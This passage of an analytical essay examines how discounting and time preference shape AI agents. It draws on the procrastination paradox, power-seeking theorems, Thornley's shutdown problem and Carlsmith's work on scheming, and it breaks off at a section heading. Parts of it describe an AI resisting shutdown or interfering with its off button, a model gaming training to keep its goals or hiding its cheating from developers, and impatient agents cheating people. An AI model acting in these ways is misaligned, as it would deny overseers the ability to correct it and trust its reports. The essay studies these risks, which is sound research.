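Researchers who study agents that rewrite their own code ran into a similar problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or find an argument that it will press it later. It concludes that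 the goal will be achieved either way, so it does nothing. Every later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

Unlike the agent that holds out for (k − 1)/k, this one has nothing to gain by waiting. It doesn't care when the button is pressed, and at each step it trusts a later self to press it. If it compared whole plans, it would see that never pressing the button fails, but it judges only one step at a time. A known last step would solve the problem, because the agent would have no later self to rely on after that step and would have to press the button by then.

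A self-improving agent needs some trust of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that changes its code only if it can prove that the change is safe. To approve a successor that also works by proof, the agent has to assume that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system can assume this about all of its own proofs. A system that makes this assumption can prove any statement, including that it is fine not to press the button. An agent that drops the assumption presses the button, but it can't approve even obviously safe changes to itself.

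An endless chain of different systems has a similar problem. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories that all extend ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*, so they hold only in number systems with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. Roughly, an agent using these theories could believe that it will press the button at some step, but it might never be able to reach that step by counting.

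Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. One gives the agent a limited amount of trust, so that it can approve only a fixed number of rewrites, such as seven. The other allows endless rewrites but restricts the trust to claims that an agent can check one finite stretch at a time, such as the claim that it will not destroy the world before a given date. To express the agent's goal in that form, they discount later rewards so that everything after a sufficiently distant date matters very little. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems in this research, mentions two other designs that avoid the paradox.

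### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to give the agent a fixed lifespan and ignore any reward after it ends. But Hutter notes that people seldom know the lifespan in advance, because how long they are willing to run a system often depends on how well it performs. Such an agent also has no preference for early rewards over late ones within its lifespan. In the waiting example, an agent that expects to exist for 1,000 steps but loses power after 900 gets nothing.

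Chess programs often use a moving window instead. At each move, they look a set number of steps ahead and ignore anything later. This can make an agent keep revising its plan. Suppose the waiting agent has a window of two steps. At step k, it can get (k − 1)/k by acting now or k/(k + 1) by acting at the next step. The second is larger, so it plans to wait one step. The window then moves, and it makes the same choice again. This agent never acts even though it looks only two steps ahead, so endless waiting doesn't show that an agent is far-sighted.

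Geometric discounting, the standard model with a single discount factor γ, avoids this problem. The relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they approach, so the agent keeps to its plans. The waiting agent acts at step 5 and collects 0.8 when γ = 0.95, and acts at step 32 and collects about 0.97 when γ = 0.999.

Exponential discounting requires someone to choose γ, and the choice sets a time scale for everything the agent does. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, called exponential discounting "no real solution" for this reason. Moving γ towards 1 brings back the original problems. With any fixed γ below 1, an agent that chooses repeatedly between slot machines may stick with an inferior one forever, because the benefit of finding a better one is too far off to justify the search. The objection that γ is arbitrary is much weaker if γ is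 the agent's actual chance of surviving each step, because the time scale then comes from the agent's circumstances.

Another approach is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age, as it does under the 1/k² weighting that Legg and Hutter considered. These weights depend on the date of a reward and not on the delay before it, so the agent keeps to its plans. A new agent with these weights would act at step 2 of the waiting problem and collect 0.5. Given the same problem at age 1,000, it would wait 23 steps and collect about 0.96.

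Hutter gives a formula for the effective horizon under each kind of discount. The last two columns here apply the formulas to agents of two ages.

| Discount | Weight of the reward at step k | Effective horizon at age k | At age 100 | At age 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifespan, m = 1,000 | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | about 450 | about 50 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | γᵏ | ln 0.5 / ln γ | 69 | 69 |
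| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 100 | 900 |
| Power, ε = 0.5 | 1/k^(1+ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about 300 | about 2,700 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k(ln k)²) | about k² | about 10,000 | about 810,000 |

The last four rows all describe agents that go on forever. At age 900 their effective horizons range from 69 steps to about 810,000.

A growing horizon can make the value an agent puts on its future approach the long-run average reward. Suppose good spells that give a reward of 1 per step alternate with bad spells that give 0, and each spell is one step longer than the last. The long-run average is one half, and the value that an agent with quadratic weights puts on its future also approaches one half. A geometric agent's valuation keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0, because the spells outgrow its fixed horizon. Hutter proves that if the long-run average and the discounted value of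 the future both converge, they converge to the same number.

If the horizon is limited to a multiple of the agent's age, a young agent is very short-sighted, however much is at stake later. Designers also have to decide when the agent's clock starts and whether an updated copy inherits the original's age. In 2003 Hutter was uncomfortable with this kind of limit. He preferred a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. The horizon then grows faster than any computable function. But no program can calculate K(k) for every k, so a real machine could only approximate these weights.

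### A planning agent under different discounts

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested some of these discounts on a simulated agent. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take a reward of 4 or pass it up, and passing it up six times in a row earned 1,000. Always taking the 4 gave a total of 792, while always passing it up gave 33,000. The agent knew the rules and planned by sampling possible sequences of actions.

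With geometric discounting, the agent always took the 4 when γ was 0.4 or lower and always held out for the 1,000 when γ was 0.6 or higher. It searched up to ten steps ahead in both cases, far enough to find the 1,000, so the discount, not planning depth, made the difference. The agent also held out when γ was 1, which means no discounting. Its reward sums stayed finite even then because its search stopped after ten steps.

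With power discounting, the agent took the 4 for about 100 steps, then held out more and more often until it held out every time. It had become far-sighted with age, as the theory predicts, but its total was only 15,412, less than half of what it could have earned by holding out from the start.

An agent that used hyperbolic discounting never stopped procrastinating. Its weights have the form 1/(1 + κd), where d is the delay, so they fall steeply at first and slowly later. With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the reward of 4 now and start working towards the reward of 1,000 at the next step. It made this plan 200 times and finished with 792. The agent procrastinated like this at only one of the settings tested, and the results around that setting are hard to interpret. The paper reports more far-sighted behaviour at higher values of κ, though by its own formula a higher κ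 means steeper discounting.

The same formula gave the chance of survival for an agent unsure of its hazard rate. That agent would not procrastinate in this way, because it lowers its estimate of the hazard rate as it survives, which keeps its plans consistent. The simulated agent restarted the same curve at every step, as if each step were its first.

### Does an endless future make discounting unavoidable?

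In the forum debate about building discounting into machines, one side argued that any agent which might live forever, or which cares about an infinite future, has to discount. On this argument, nothing keeps the agent's ideal utilities finite without discounting. If they are infinite, so is any practical approximation to them, and comparing two infinite numbers won't reveal a finite difference between two options.

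The other side replied that the future is long but finite, because the universe will eventually run down, and that the useful question is whether to discount on a scale of one year, a thousand years or a billion. It added that a machine would still discount for uncertainty. Its opponents answered, half in jest, that there would be billions of years to work on that problem.

The reply is probably right about physics, but a finite future is not enough to solve the problem. The agent with a trillion days to live still works for a million days before its first holiday, and an agent that is certain to end eventually can still have an infinite expected life. The argument for discounting is right that something has to limit the weight of the distant future. Leike cites a proof that an optimal policy always exists if rewards are bounded, the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations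 at each step, and the discount weights have a finite sum. The waiting example meets all of these conditions except the finite sum.

That condition is very easy to meet, though. With γ = 1 − 10⁻¹², the weights have a finite sum and the effective horizon is about 690 billion steps, so an agent that has to discount doesn't have to be short-sighted in practice. The theory needs a discount, but that doesn't show that a real machine will have one. A machine without one would do whatever its algorithm produced, as the simulated agent with γ = 1 did.

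Research on idealised agents still relies on discounting. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1 to define what their agent maximises. A defender of the chain could therefore read "in effect infinite" as a γ extremely close to 1. That claim is coherent, but an agent's possible lifespan supports it only if the agent is time-neutral.

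## Discounting the future, and whether a rational agent would keep doing it

An agent isn't time-neutral just because it doesn't age, so the argument needs another reason to expect that an AI would be. Its defenders could say that a capable agent would remove its own time preference, or that time preference is irrational to begin with. Both claims are easy to confuse with the true claim that discounting for uncertainty shrinks as a system becomes safer.

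A time-neutral agent that faces a hazard rate of 1% a year has an effective horizon of 69 years. An impatient agent with the same hazard rate and a time preference of 1% a year discounts the future at 2% a year, so its effective horizon is 35 years. If engineers cut the hazard rate to 0.1%, the time-neutral agent's horizon would grow to 693 years, but the impatient agent's would grow only to 63. Even if they removed the hazard, the impatient agent's horizon would be only 69 years.

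Better protection doesn't remove all discounting for uncertainty, since people may still break their promises to a perfectly safe agent or undo its work. Even a time-neutral agent may also prefer resources now to the same resources next year, because it can invest them in the meantime.

### The 99%/1% example with a little impatience

The agent that gave a 1% probability to lasting forever expected 10,099 years of value, nearly all of it from the permanent case. Suppose it now has a time preference of 1% a year. In the risky case, the hazard rate and the time preference add up to 2% a year, so its life is worth 50 years instead of 100. In the permanent case, only the time preference applies, so an endless life is worth 100 years. After weighting by probability, the risky case contributes 49.5 years and the permanent case 1, for a total of 50.5 years.

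Much weaker time preferences have a large effect too:

| Time preference per year | Total expected value | Share from the permanent case | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,099 | 99% | about 495,000 years |
| 0.001% | 1,099 | 91% | about 60,000 years |
| 0.01% | 198 | about half | about 360 years |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | about 72 years |
| 1% | 50.5 | 2% | about 35 years |

The two cases contribute equally when the agent's time preference is about 0.01% a year, or 1% a century. Few people would call an agent impatient for giving an event a hundred years away 99% of the weight of the same event today. Yet a constant time preference rate ρ limits the value of an endless life to 1/ρ years, so no life can be worth more than 10,000 years to that agent. A small chance of permanence therefore dominates the calculation only if the agent is almost perfectly time-neutral. Even so, an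 agent with a time preference of 0.01% a year has a horizon of 360 years, which is very long by human standards.

### Would an agent remove its own time preference?

A system that can rewrite its own code could in principle change its time preference. Suppose it discounts future value at a constant 1% a year and could replace itself, without using any resources, with a version that values all times equally. The new version would make trades that the old one would refuse, such as giving up 100 units of value in year 10 to gain 101 in year 200.

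The agent can judge the change only by its current weights. By those weights, the 100 units in year 10 are worth about 90 and the 101 units in year 200 are worth about 14, so the trade looks like a loss. The change would affect only choices on which the two versions disagree, and each of those would look like a loss too. The agent therefore has no reason to become patient and some reason to stop anyone who tries to make it so. Bostrom's point that agents have reason to preserve their goals applies to time preference as well.

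Greater intelligence doesn't change this, because a smarter agent would only see more accurately what a patient successor would give up. By the same argument, a time-neutral agent has no reason to become impatient. If either agent can rewrite itself freely, it should keep the discount rate it started with.

There are exceptions, because an agent may benefit now from being patient later. Trading partners might offer better terms on a long contract to an agent they expect to honour it. But a binding promise or a deposit would usually reassure them just as well, without affecting the agent's other choices.

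### Agents that reverse their own plans

The argument so far depends on geometric discounting. Many other rules also discount a reward based only on its delay, and an agent that uses one applies the same curve each time it decides, measuring delays from that moment. The economist Robert Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that geometric discounting is the only rule of this kind under which an agent always keeps to its plans.

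*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extends the result to agents whose discounting may change with age. Such an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, at any later time, its weights for future dates are its original weights for those dates multiplied by a single number. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans. The age-dependent discounts in the previous section meet this condition.

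An agent might give a reward d years away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1d)², which makes its effective horizon about 10 years. Suppose it must choose between 100 units in year 10 and 115 units in year 11. Today the smaller reward is worth 25 to it and the larger one about 26, so it plans to wait for the larger one. In year 10, the 100 units are available at once and the 115 units are worth only about 95 to it, so it now prefers the 100. A trader could charge it a small fee today to switch from the earlier reward to the later one, and another fee in year 10 to switch back. The agent would then have the reward it started with and have paid two fees.

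An agent whose discount weights will change has reason to bind its later self. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the value of foresight and binding with an example. An agent can take a safe option now, worth 8 by its present weights, or go on to a second step, where it must choose between options worth 9 and 5 by those same weights. By then its weights will have changed, and it will choose the option worth 5. If the agent doesn't foresee this, it goes on and gets 5. If it foresees this but can't bind its later self, it takes the safe 8. If it can bind its later self, it gets 9, so it should be willing to sacrifice up to one unit of value for the power to do so.

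Foresight generally works less well when an agent cannot bind its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that such an agent might treat its later selves as other players in a game, with each choosing the best action given what the rest will do. They apply this to the agent with a two-step window that waits forever for a slightly larger reward. Each self should act if it expects the next self to wait, and wait if it expects the next self to act. This leaves two stable patterns, in which the agent is prepared to act either at odd steps or at even steps, and they give different rewards. The agent gets some reward in both, but the theory doesn't determine which pattern its later selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use discounts that never cause such conflicts.

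An agent with reason to bind itself wants its later selves to keep using the weights it has today, attached to fixed dates. This does not give it reason to become time-neutral. For the agent with the 10-year horizon, however, binding would lengthen the horizons of its later selves. Its discount curve is steep at first and then flattens, so a later self bound to today's weights compares dates far along the flat part. That self would have an effective horizon of about 110 years in year 100 and about 1,010 years in year 1,000. If the agent never bound itself, its horizon would still be about 10 years on both dates.

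This gives the chain some support, since a long-lived agent of this kind could choose to become far-sighted. But it would become far-sighted in a period that matters little to it when it makes the choice, because it places only about 9% of its total weight on everything after year 100. The effect also depends on the shape of its discount curve. An agent that weighs the next 100 years equally and ignores everything later would bind its successors to ignore everything after a fixed date. In year 99, its successor would care about only one more year, even if it was going to exist forever.

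An agent's need to bind itself depends on how far its discounting departs from a consistent rule. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from changes of plan, measured by the agent's original weights, is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive times, plus a small allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cause little loss, and an agent with such errors would gain little by rewriting itself.

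### Does reason require time-neutrality?

An agent that won't give up geometric discounting to serve its own goals should perhaps give it up because time preference is a mistake. Henry Sidgwick defended this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that a reasonable person gives equal concern to every part of their life. He thought people may neglect a later pleasure because it is less certain, but not just because it is later.

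The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) took a similar position in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asks how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. But in a talk three years earlier, he had said that the eventual cooling of the world didn't trouble him much, because its present value at compound discount was almost nothing.

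David Brink's *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2011) distinguishes a sacrifice for one's own future from a sacrifice for someone else. A person who goes to the dentist to avoid worse pain next year is compensated for the pain now, because they also receive the later benefit. When one person suffers for another's benefit, nobody compensates the sufferer. On this view, a person who refuses to go to the dentist makes themselves worse off overall.

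Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) argue in *Against Time Bias* that philosophers who condemn a preference for the near should also condemn a preference for the future, such as wanting a painful operation to be over even if that means it was a longer one. Many of those philosophers accept the second preference, but Greene and Sullivan think this combination is unstable and that the consistent position is neutrality about all times. They argue partly that both preferences are arbitrary, because a pain's distance from the present changes constantly and has no effect on how much the pain hurts.

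David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting that discounting the future is irrational in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought people can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. A preference can therefore be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or a bad choice of means. Hume concluded that knowingly preferring a lesser good to a greater one is not contrary to reason. Later in the book, though, he blamed the human preference for the near over the remote for some of our most damaging errors. The present-day philosopher Arif Ahmed also treats time preference as no more irrational than other preferences.

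Hume's view answers the charge of arbitrariness well when the agent is an AI with an unusual goal. An AI that wants paperclips and not staples also has an arbitrary preference. If that isn't irrational, it is hard to see why preferring paperclips this year to paperclips next year would be. A defender of neutrality could reply that the AI already values paperclips, and that a paperclip is the same whenever someone makes it. But this assumes that the AI's goal is for there to be paperclips regardless of date, and if its goal is to have paperclips soon, the date is part of what it wants.

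Sidgwick had noticed a related weakness in his own position. If an egoist can ask why they should give up their happiness for the greater happiness of someone else, a sceptic can ask, on similar grounds, why they should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Derek Parfit built on this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under the self-interest theory of rationality, a person may favour themselves over other people but may not favour the present over other times. Parfit argued that this middle position is hard to defend, because the grounds for questioning concern for other people are also grounds for questioning concern for one's own future.

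Parfit also described a kind of discounting that depends on psychological connection rather than on time itself. People's memories, intentions and characters change over the years, and he thought that someone could reasonably care less about a later self only weakly connected to them. This could apply to a system that repeatedly rewrote itself. However, Ahmed argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018) that the standard version of this argument supports only a form of discounting that leaves an agent open to exploitation, as in the trader example.

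I find the case for neutrality persuasive for human prudence but weak as a prediction about AI. Brink's argument is based on the interests of a single person who gains and loses over a lifetime, and an AI that ranks outcomes by a numerical goal may have no such interests. Even if time preference is irrational in Sidgwick's sense, an AI could understand the argument perfectly and still keep that preference, just as the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could be highly intelligent and remain indifferent to it. The argument would change the AI's behaviour only if its goals or training made it respond to such arguments.

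### What coherence and morality add

Another approach avoids this problem by relying on coherence, since an incoherent agent does worse by its own standards. The usual axioms of expected utility require an agent to be able to compare any two options, avoid circular preferences, and treat probabilities consistently. But Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. If each outcome is a complete history of the world, a coherent agent can rank histories by how much good they contain, or by how much of that good comes early.

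The trader's trick works only against an agent that reverses its preferences, so it fails against a geometric discounter, which never pays to undo its own plan. Coherence can therefore count against hyperbolic discounting, but not against a constant time preference of 1% or even 50% a year.

Axioms that do mention time can even imply impatience. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans started from a few conditions on how an agent ranks endless streams of consumption, and derived that the agent must show some impatience. One condition was that the agent's preference between two streams should not change if both are delayed equally and preceded by the same consumption. Not everyone accepts these conditions as requirements of reason, but they make it harder to argue that coherence leads to neutrality.

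Moral arguments against discounting are stronger than the prudential ones. Parfit compared harming future people to shooting an arrow into a distant wood and wounding a stranger. Distance in space doesn't excuse the harm, and Parfit saw no reason why distance in time should be a better excuse. With a time preference of 1% a year, one life today counts as much as about 22,000 lives a thousand years from now, which very few people would accept as a moral claim.

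But these arguments concern how much outcomes matter from an impartial point of view. An AI that aims to maximise a company's profits this year is pursuing a different goal, not making a mistake about the moral value of future people. The moral arguments affect an AI's time preference only if its goal is to do what is morally best, or if its designers accept the arguments and build it accordingly. The concern for the far future then comes from the goal or the designers, so even a system due to run for a single day could have it.

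Designers who accept the arguments face a dilemma. There may be safety reasons to make a powerful AI impatient, but an impatient AI that managed resources for everyone would sacrifice later generations for small gains today.

### Patience in the theorems about power

The safety reasons come partly from formal work on when an agent benefits from gaining power or avoiding shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of situations, or *states*, and receive a reward in each. It examines which actions are best for most of the ways rewards could be assigned to states. It measures a state's power by how much value an agent starting there could obtain, on average, across many possible goals.

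In the paper's main example, an agent at a junction can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a permanent off state. The left room has one spot where the agent can stay forever, and the right room has two. The off state has a reward like any other state, so an agent may do best by shutting down.

When γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward in the next state. If the rewards in all the states are independent and follow the same distribution, each of the three moves is equally likely to lead to the highest reward, so shutting down is best a third of the time. When γ is 1, the agent considers only its average reward over the long run. Rewards along the way no longer count, so how often shutting down is best depends on how many places the agent could end up in. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, shutting down is best about 24% of the time.

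The gap grows with the size of the environment. Suppose the agent still has three possible moves, but staying on gives it access to 999 states in which it could remain forever. At γ = 0, shutting down is still best a third of the time. At γ = 1, if the agent's choice depends only on which state is best to remain in, shutting down is best only once in a thousand times. Turner and colleagues prove a general result along these lines for agents that maximise average reward, and conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions would give such an agent a reason to avoid being eaten by a ghost immediately.

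All the agents in this model live forever unless they enter the off state, whatever the value of γ. Their patience, γ, determines how much distant possibilities affect what they do.

Some of the results don't depend on patience. The options in the room on the right include a copy of those in the room on the left, and Turner and colleagues prove that going right is best at least as often as going left for every γ from 0 to 1. But this result needs exact symmetries, which they describe as hard to satisfy. The results that apply to more realistic environments are for γ = 1.

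For γ close to 1, the 2019 paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), partly connects the two cases. It proves that, for almost all reward functions, a given long-run outcome is as likely to be optimal at γ = 1 as it is for policies that remain best as γ approaches 1. This extends the results on where agents end up, but it doesn't settle the conjecture about resources.

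The environment determines how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. Suppose an agent can either shut down and receive a reward of 0.6 at every step from then on, or stay on, receive nothing for 100 steps, and then receive 0.9 at every step. Staying on is better only if γ is above about 0.996, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 171 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 would shut down, although it could have stayed on forever and received more in the long run.

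Theorems like these show what is best for most reward functions, but they leave open how much that reveals about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of counting implies that most agents would go there. If that seems absurd because Dreamland's states are all so similar, then counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

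A related theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, also requires a patient agent. They start with a reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, then swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad explains that after this swap, shutting down is no longer best if γ is high enough. But the theorem shows that an AI would probably resist shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce either reward function. Thorstad finds this implausible because systems generalise from what they have learned. For example, an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

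These objections weaken the step from patience to dangerous behaviour, but they don't affect the finding that matters for the chain of argument, that something other than the agent's possible lifespan has to determine γ.

### What a patient agent would pay to avoid shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) connects patience and shutdown without averaging over reward functions. He considers an agent whose operators can press a button to turn it off. The agent might be able to interfere with the button, but doing so would use up time, energy or computing power. If interfering took enough of these resources, the agent would leave the button alone.

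Thornley's theorem is about how high that cost has to be. It assumes that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences aren't circular, and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and when, if ever, someone presses the button. Finally, it assumes some patience, meaning that in at least one case the agent would accept less now to get more later.

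Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. If it is useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose also that it is indifferent between being shut down at step 2 and running through step 2, finding nothing, and then being shut down. It then prefers finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 facts at step 1 and then being shut down. So it would give up resources that could have found 50 facts to keep its shutdown button unpressed for one more step.

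If the agent discounts geometrically, it would give up at most 101 × γ facts for that extra step, which is about 10 facts when γ is 0.1 and almost 100 when γ is 0.99. The value of γ matters far more if avoiding shutdown once would let the agent go on finding 101 facts at every step forever. The most it would give up is then about 11 facts when γ is 0.1, hardly more than for one extra step. This limit rises to 101 facts when γ is 0.5 and 9,999 when γ is 0.99, which is about a hundred times what the agent would give up for one extra step at that same γ.

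The theorem covers both patient agents that want to stay on and patient agents that want to be shut down. An agent that expects its future to go badly may give something up to have someone press the button. Patience determines how much an agent will give up to influence whether the button is pressed, whichever outcome it prefers.

An agent might also have obeying shutdown requests as one of its goals. Interfering with the button would then make it less successful by its own standards, so it may refuse to interfere however patient it is. Thorstad makes a similar point about another of Thornley's theorems. He adds that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about harm should take this into account. Thornley doubts that designers can rely on an aversion to interfering with the button. Training might teach an agent to avoid only the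 kinds of interference it was tested on, or the aversion might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

Thornley therefore considers training agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for later successes. He finds this promising, but notes that an agent that won't wait for results can't do much useful work. An agent with no patience at all would consider only its next action and would appear to an observer to be "flailing wildly". The approach would work only if interfering with the button in practice always required a greater sacrifice than an agent patient enough to be useful would accept.

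### How an impatient agent can do harm

Impatience makes an agent less willing to give things up in order to survive, but it doesn't make the agent cautious about what it does in the meantime. If an agent halves the weight of an outcome for each day of delay, a catastrophe a year away has less than 1/10¹⁰⁹ of the weight it would have today. Unless some other goal held it back, the agent would accept almost any disaster a year from now in return for a slight gain today.

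An agent that discounts the future heavily would also have less reason to cooperate. Suppose it earns 3 at every step while it works honestly with people, but could cheat them once and earn 5. They would then stop trusting it, and it would earn only 1 at each later step. Honesty is at least as good for the agent as cheating only if γ is at least 0.5. Below that, the agent gives too little weight to the later loss of trust to be deterred by it, and the threat of being shut down afterwards can fail for the same reason. A fast system can take many actions before anyone shuts it down. If it can move money, release software or control machinery within minutes, even an effective horizon of an hour gives it enough time to do serious damage.

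## How finite training and later selection shape an AI's concern for the future

In the theorems about power and shutdown, the theorist chooses the discount factor γ, but nobody directly chooses one for a chatbot or a coding agent. Developers build such a system by adjusting billions of numbers, called *parameters*, until it does its tasks well, and any concern it has for the future results from that process. The training algorithm often has a discount factor, but that only determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards in the same episode, and the finished model may weigh the future quite differently.

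### How an episode changes a model

Suppose developers train a language model to fix software bugs. In each training episode, the model gets a bug and an hour to work on it. It reads files, edits lines and runs programs, choosing each action partly at random from those its parameters make likely. At the end of the hour, a program tests the result and returns a reward, such as 1 if the software works and 0 if it doesn't. Before the next episode starts, the training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the chosen actions more likely if the reward was better than usual, or less likely if it was worse.

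In one of the simplest versions, the change to the parameters θ is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log P(actions)

where α is a small step size, R is the reward, b is the average reward on similar tasks, and the last term is the direction that makes those actions more likely.

Only R depends on how the actions turned out. If the repaired software crashes three years later, the crash can't affect an update that the algorithm made after an hour. Developers could wait longer before scoring the work, but once they stop training, later events can't change the parameters.

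The formula also has no term for the model's possible lifespan. Two identical models that go through identical episodes get identical updates, even if the developers plan to delete one the next day and run the other for centuries. The plan could affect the updates only if the models knew about it and acted on it.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether AIs might behave well in training to gain power later. He defines the *incentivized episode* as the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because no update can depend on later events, and it is often much shorter.

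The incentivized episode may differ from what developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. For example, a language model learns to predict text one word or part of a word at a time, but Carlsmith notes that the usual training method also rewards it for work at one word that helps it predict later ones. The incentivized episode therefore extends beyond a single prediction, even though each prediction could naturally be called an episode. Finding out how far the incentives reach requires examining the algorithm, and preferably testing it.

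### Not rewarding a concern is different from removing it

Carlsmith imagines a model that developers train to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. The model might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or over all time. If grabbing every coin in sight is the best way to pursue either goal, both produce the same actions and rewards. The training updates then don't push the model toward the longer-term goal, but they don't remove it either.

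The two goals lead to different behavior when the model can give up coins now for more coins later. A model with the longer-term goal would make that trade and get less reward, so the update would make the trade less likely next time. This pressure is weaker when such trades are rare. If one episode in 1,000 offers a trade that reduces that episode's reward by a tenth, the longer-term goal lowers the average reward by only 0.01%, which could easily be too little to matter.

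Evolution is an example of a finite process producing concern for a much longer future. It has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions in a trillion years, yet some people care about what happens then. Carlsmith warns against relying on this example, because many people who think carefully about their goals still focus on the near term.

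Developers can increase the pressure by deliberately offering trades that sacrifice reward and penalising the model when it accepts. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that knows it is in training and wants coins over all time may decline a trade because accepting would lead to an update that weakens its goal. It then gets the full reward and keeps the goal.

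### How a beyond-episode goal could arise

A *beyond-episode goal* concerns what happens after the period to which training responds. The simplest way for a model to acquire one is to learn a goal without a time limit. If developers give a model five minutes for each mathematics problem, it may learn the goal of solving the problem, which a solution in the sixth minute would also satisfy. Carlsmith suggests that goals may lack time limits by default, because a model would have to learn the limit in addition to the goal. A model's concept of calendar time may also be poorly developed while its goals form. It might learn to finish a task within 100 clicks, whether those take a minute or a week.

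The penalty for giving up present reward still applies. If the model spent its five minutes writing an appeal for mathematicians to solve the problem within the next century, it would get no reward, even if the appeal made a solution more likely. Thinking about the next century also takes time that the model could spend on the problem. But if the model solves the problem directly without thinking about later consequences, it loses neither reward nor time, and the goal can survive.

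Even so, a goal without a deadline need not involve concern for the unlimited future. A model that wants one problem solved, like the AI that counts the sand on Boracay, is nearly finished once it has solved that problem. Other goals hardly concern consequences. For example, a model might want its answer to be honest without caring about the answer's effects.

Developers may also create long-term goals by rewarding actions that look good for the long term. A company that wants an AI to raise its profits over the next year can't wait a year to score each decision, so a manager might score each one immediately by its expected profit. The incentivized episode is still short, because the training updates depend on the manager's forecast, not the actual profits. But if the manager is a good judge, the model may get the most reward by really aiming at next year's profits.

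When a manager rewards a model for giving up profit today for more profit later, thinking about next year helps the model choose well and has few of its usual drawbacks. The model might instead learn to seek the manager's approval, especially if the manager is easy to fool. If the manager is hard to fool, thinking about how to impress them is wasted effort, so training favours a model that just pursues profit. Either way, a manager who ignores everything after next year gives the model no reason to care about later years.

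A more direct approach is to train on long projects. If the reward arrives after a month, training directly favours a model that considers the whole month, but not one that cares about what happens afterwards. A model that sacrificed results within the month for the sake of the distant future would lose reward, just as it would in a five-minute episode. Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and gets better at predicting them, which also makes it easier to think a little further ahead. He has a hunch that a model that cares about a year is more likely than one that cares about five minutes to go on to care about the indefinite future, but he admits that he can't easily justify it.

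A model could also start reinforcement learning with a broad idea of what counts as itself. Before that, during *pretraining*, it learns to predict huge amounts of text that often describes an AI as a single thing with one name, however many copies are running. Developers may strengthen this idea by giving all the copies a consistent character. If such a model comes to want reward for itself, it may also want reward for its copies in other episodes.

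Concern for episodes beyond the current one can lower a model's training score if its episodes interact. For example, some developers train a model to report honestly, in a separate episode, any cheating it did on a task. A model that cares about future episodes might hide a successful trick so that the developers don't block it, and would then score badly on the report. It could also waste effort trying to make later tasks easier. If the episodes are isolated, the model can't help its other copies, so the wider concern may survive training because it has no effect.

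### When training might favour a long-term goal

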